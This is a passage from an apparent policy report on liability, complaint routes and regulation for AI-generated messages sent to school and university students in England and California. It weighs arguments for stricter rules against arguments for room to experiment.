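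To handle **complaints**, every message should name an office where a person reads the replies. A university student could ask that person why she was chosen to receive the message, have a wrong attendance record corrected and stop further messages. If she isn't satisfied, she could take a data complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, or a complaint about the university to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. The standards also require the supplier to have a formal complaints procedure, but a 13-year-old shouldn't have to work out whether her problem is with the school or a software company.

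A school or university decides why and how to use student records, so it remains responsible under data protection law even if a vendor runs the software. A student could claim compensation for harm, including distress, caused by unlawful use of her data. A claim about the message itself would be harder, because she would have to show that the university owed her a duty of care and that the message caused the harm.

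English courts haven't settled whether universities owe students a general duty of care. In 2024 the High Court upheld a finding that the University of Bristol had discriminated against Natasha Abrahart, a disabled student who died by suicide, but it didn't decide that question. If a university's AI agent invites students to say how they feel, the university may find it harder to argue that it took on no responsibility for their answers. Schools have clearer duties because their pupils are children in their care.

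In California, another law that took effect in January 2026 prevents a company or institution that developed, modified or used an AI from escaping liability for harm by arguing that the AI acted on its own, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. The defendant can still argue that the message didn't cause the harm.

### Stricter rules or room to experiment?

Supporters of stricter rules can point out that existing law barely addresses the objection that nobody checks these messages. Disclosure rules deal at least partly with machine authorship, and opt-outs help people who didn't ask for the messages. A law could require human review for a few kinds of message, such as those about bereavement or self-harm, without requiring someone to read every reminder.

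The difference in how laws treat companion apps and other products is another reason for stricter rules. Shi and colleagues want laws like SB 243 to cover general-purpose chatbots explicitly, and their argument would also apply to a course assistant that gradually becomes a student's main source of comfort. Students also have less choice than ordinary customers, because they can't reasonably be expected to leave a university to avoid its software.

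The argument for looser rules is that broad ones can remove useful products along with harmful ones. In 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, he supported the bill's aim but objected that its restrictions were too broad and could have unintended effects. Adam's Law may still push companies to exclude children, because operators that do so avoid most of the law's duties. That would protect children from manipulative companion chatbots, but it could also deny them a helpful study assistant.

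Strict rules can also increase surveillance. To check ages, a company may need to scan users' faces or inspect their identity documents. Under England's standards, products should report on each pupil's emotional engagement. These reports give staff an early warning, but they also record how much a child confides in software, even if they leave out what the child wrote.

Adam's Law lets public prosecutors seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, so one mistake affecting 200 children could cost an operator up to $1 million. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher, but a small educational company would find such a penalty much harder to survive than OpenAI would. Operators with annual revenue below $500 million don't need independent audits until 2032. This delay helps small companies compete, but many school products may go unaudited for years.

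The disagreement depends partly on whether institutions would learn anything from greater freedom. A trial with adults who have opted in, a comparison group, staff on call and a commitment to publish any harm is much easier to justify than a rollout in which a university turns on an agent for everyone and measures only how often they log in. Regulators can advise on such trials before they start. The ICO's *Jisc regulatory sandbox final report* describes how the regulator advised Jisc on its wellbeing code through a scheme for testing new uses of data, and a university planning a trial of generated messages could ask for similar help.
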